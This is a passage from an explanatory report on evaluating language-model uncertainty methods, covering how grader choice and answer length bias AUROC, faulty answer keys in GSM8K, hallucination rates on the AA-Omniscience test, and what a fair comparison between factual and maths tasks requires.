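| S | Short | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| T | Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 |

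With the true labels, the score that rises with length has an AUROC of 0.83 and the other score has 1.0. A single wrong grade changes these to 1.0 and 0.67, respectively, which reverses their order.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each answered every question in one complete sentence. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading test. Four people also graded 450 of the answers. The table shows how well each grader agreed with these people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows how strongly the grader's marks correlated with answer length in tokens. Some graders appear more than once because the experiment used several pass marks.

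| Grader | Pass mark | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model (Qwen2.5 72B) | None needed | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L, share of the key's words only | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT, similarity of embeddings | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| ROUGE-1, overlap of single words | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
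| ROUGE-L | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| SQuAD score, overlap in any order | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore, similarity of tokens | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |

The human graders agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the judging model and AlignScore agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Most of the other automatic graders agreed poorly with people and favoured short answers.

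The ranking of the uncertainty methods depended on the grader. Sequence probability had a correlation of −0.9 with answer length. Length alone, used as an uncertainty score, competed well with the uncertainty methods when the grader measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when the grader was AlignScore or the judging model.

Trained detectors can also learn a grader's bias. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on word-overlap grades and another on the judging model's grades. The first probe's scores had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while the second's had none. The second probe may still have had an advantage when the same model graded the test, because it could have learned that model's other biases.

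The best pass mark also depended on the dataset, so the same program can produce grades of very different quality on two factual datasets. With a pass mark of 0.1, ROUGE-L's agreement with human grades was 0.41 to 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.10 to 0.13 on SimpleQA. With 0.3, it was 0.07 to 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.38 to 0.48 on SimpleQA. Chen and colleagues used 0.3 for TriviaQA, a pass mark that should work better on short answers than on the full sentences in this experiment.

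Santilli and colleagues suggest that their findings may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the first LM-Polygraph paper (2023). Vashurin and colleagues' later benchmark used AlignScore on TriviaQA, so its results should be less affected by this bias.

The experiment did not include maths. Grading maths responses by matching final numbers should mostly avoid a bias towards length, except when responses reach the length limit. Those responses may contain no final answer, so the program marks them wrong, and their length also gives them a low sequence probability. Uncertainty scores that depend on length would then look better on maths than they would with a higher limit.

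Judging models can introduce their own biases. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge and a self-report might both be influenced by vocabulary or writing style. For instance, if a judge is stricter with answers that contain "probably", hedging will seem to predict errors better than it does. They recommend checking the judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

### Few errors and faulty answer keys

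When a model is highly accurate, it makes few errors, so the AUROC is imprecise and faulty answer keys affect it more. Suppose ten questions in a 1,000-question test have faulty keys, and the model answers all ten correctly. Those answers count as errors, although their uncertainty scores look like those of other correct answers.

The table shows the effect for different numbers of apparent errors, which include those ten. The ranges come from a standard approximation.

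| Apparent errors in 1,000 answers | 95% range for an AUROC of 0.80 | Share due to faulty keys | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68–0.92 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.73–0.87 | 20% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.76–0.84 | 5% | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.77–0.83 | 2% | 0.89 |

An uncertainty score that works equally well on both tests could therefore measure 0.88 on a factual test with 200 apparent errors and 0.70 on a maths test with 20, even though both tests have the same number of faulty answer keys. The measured value would fall less if the faulty questions were ambiguous enough for the score to rate the model's answers to them as uncertain.

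GSM8K is vulnerable to this issue. Cobbe and colleagues' contractors disagreed on about 1.7% of its problems, equivalent to about 22 of the 1,319 test problems. In Zhao's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B solved about 90% of the test set, leaving about 138 apparent errors. If all 22 disputed problems were among them, they would make up about one in six. For a model with 97% measured accuracy, they would make up more than half of its 40 apparent errors.

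These are upper estimates, because a contractor may have made a mistake on a problem whose answer key is correct, and some disputed problems will not produce an apparent error. But Qwen2.5 7B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models should make even fewer real errors. Anyone who tests uncertainty methods on GSM8K with a current model should check every apparent error by hand, which is feasible with only a few dozen.

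### Factual recall in current models

Language models still make many errors on difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. When the company launched the test in November 2025, it reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

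Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version of AA-Omniscience, 1.1, as a set of 3,000 questions without answer options. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the highest accuracy as 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

The test also measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate:

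$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave the rate in October 2026 as 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

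The number of wrong answers depends on both accuracy and the hallucination rate. The figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57%* | about 360* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65%* | 50% | about 520* |
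| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 140 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 60 |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest accuracy of the four but gives the fewest wrong answers, because it usually declines to answer or gives a partial answer when it doesn't know. An AUROC for its wrong answers would therefore be imprecise even on this difficult test.

An experimenter also has to decide how to grade a refusal. If "I do not know" counts as wrong, Argon has about 1,560 wrong answers instead of 60. If nearly all the added wrong answers are refusals, a program that only detects refusals would have an AUROC of about 0.98, although it couldn't tell any of the 60 real errors from right answers. It is better to leave refusals out of the AUROC and report their number separately.

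The hallucination rate measures how often the model answers rather than declines, so it doesn't show how well an uncertainty score would rank those answers. Even if a model guesses often, its token probabilities or samples could still identify those guesses well.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between facts and maths starts with running the same model at the same reasoning effort on both. Effort can matter a great deal. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate, for example, was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. The entropy results of Yang and colleagues showed that the choice of models matters too.

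Both tasks should also use the same prompt, but asking for written reasoning makes maths easier and may be unnatural for trivia, so it is best to test each task with and without it. The final answers should be of similar length, and each uncertainty score should use the same part of the response on both tasks, either the final answer or the whole text.

The model's accuracy should also be similar on both tasks, and low enough to leave plenty of errors. An experimenter could replace GSM8K with harder problems, or select trivia questions and maths problems that the model gets right about 80% of the time. Harder questions may produce different kinds of error, so repeating the comparison at another level of accuracy would help.

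The test for whether two answers are the same can't be identical for names and numbers. Instead, the experimenter can check a few hundred pairs from each task by hand and make sure that the error rates are similar. The same approach works for the grader. Hand-checked grades provide estimates of $r$ and $w$, which make it possible to correct the AUROC for random grading errors:

$$\text{true AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{measured AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{r + w - 1}$$

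This would restore the AUROC of 0.85 in the earlier example, but it can't correct a bias that the grader shares with the uncertainty score. The experimenter can detect such a bias by checking whether the grader makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones.

Even a well-matched comparison needs a large sample. If each task has 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and AUROCs are near 0.80, a difference in AUROC of less than about 0.055 between facts and maths could be due to chance.
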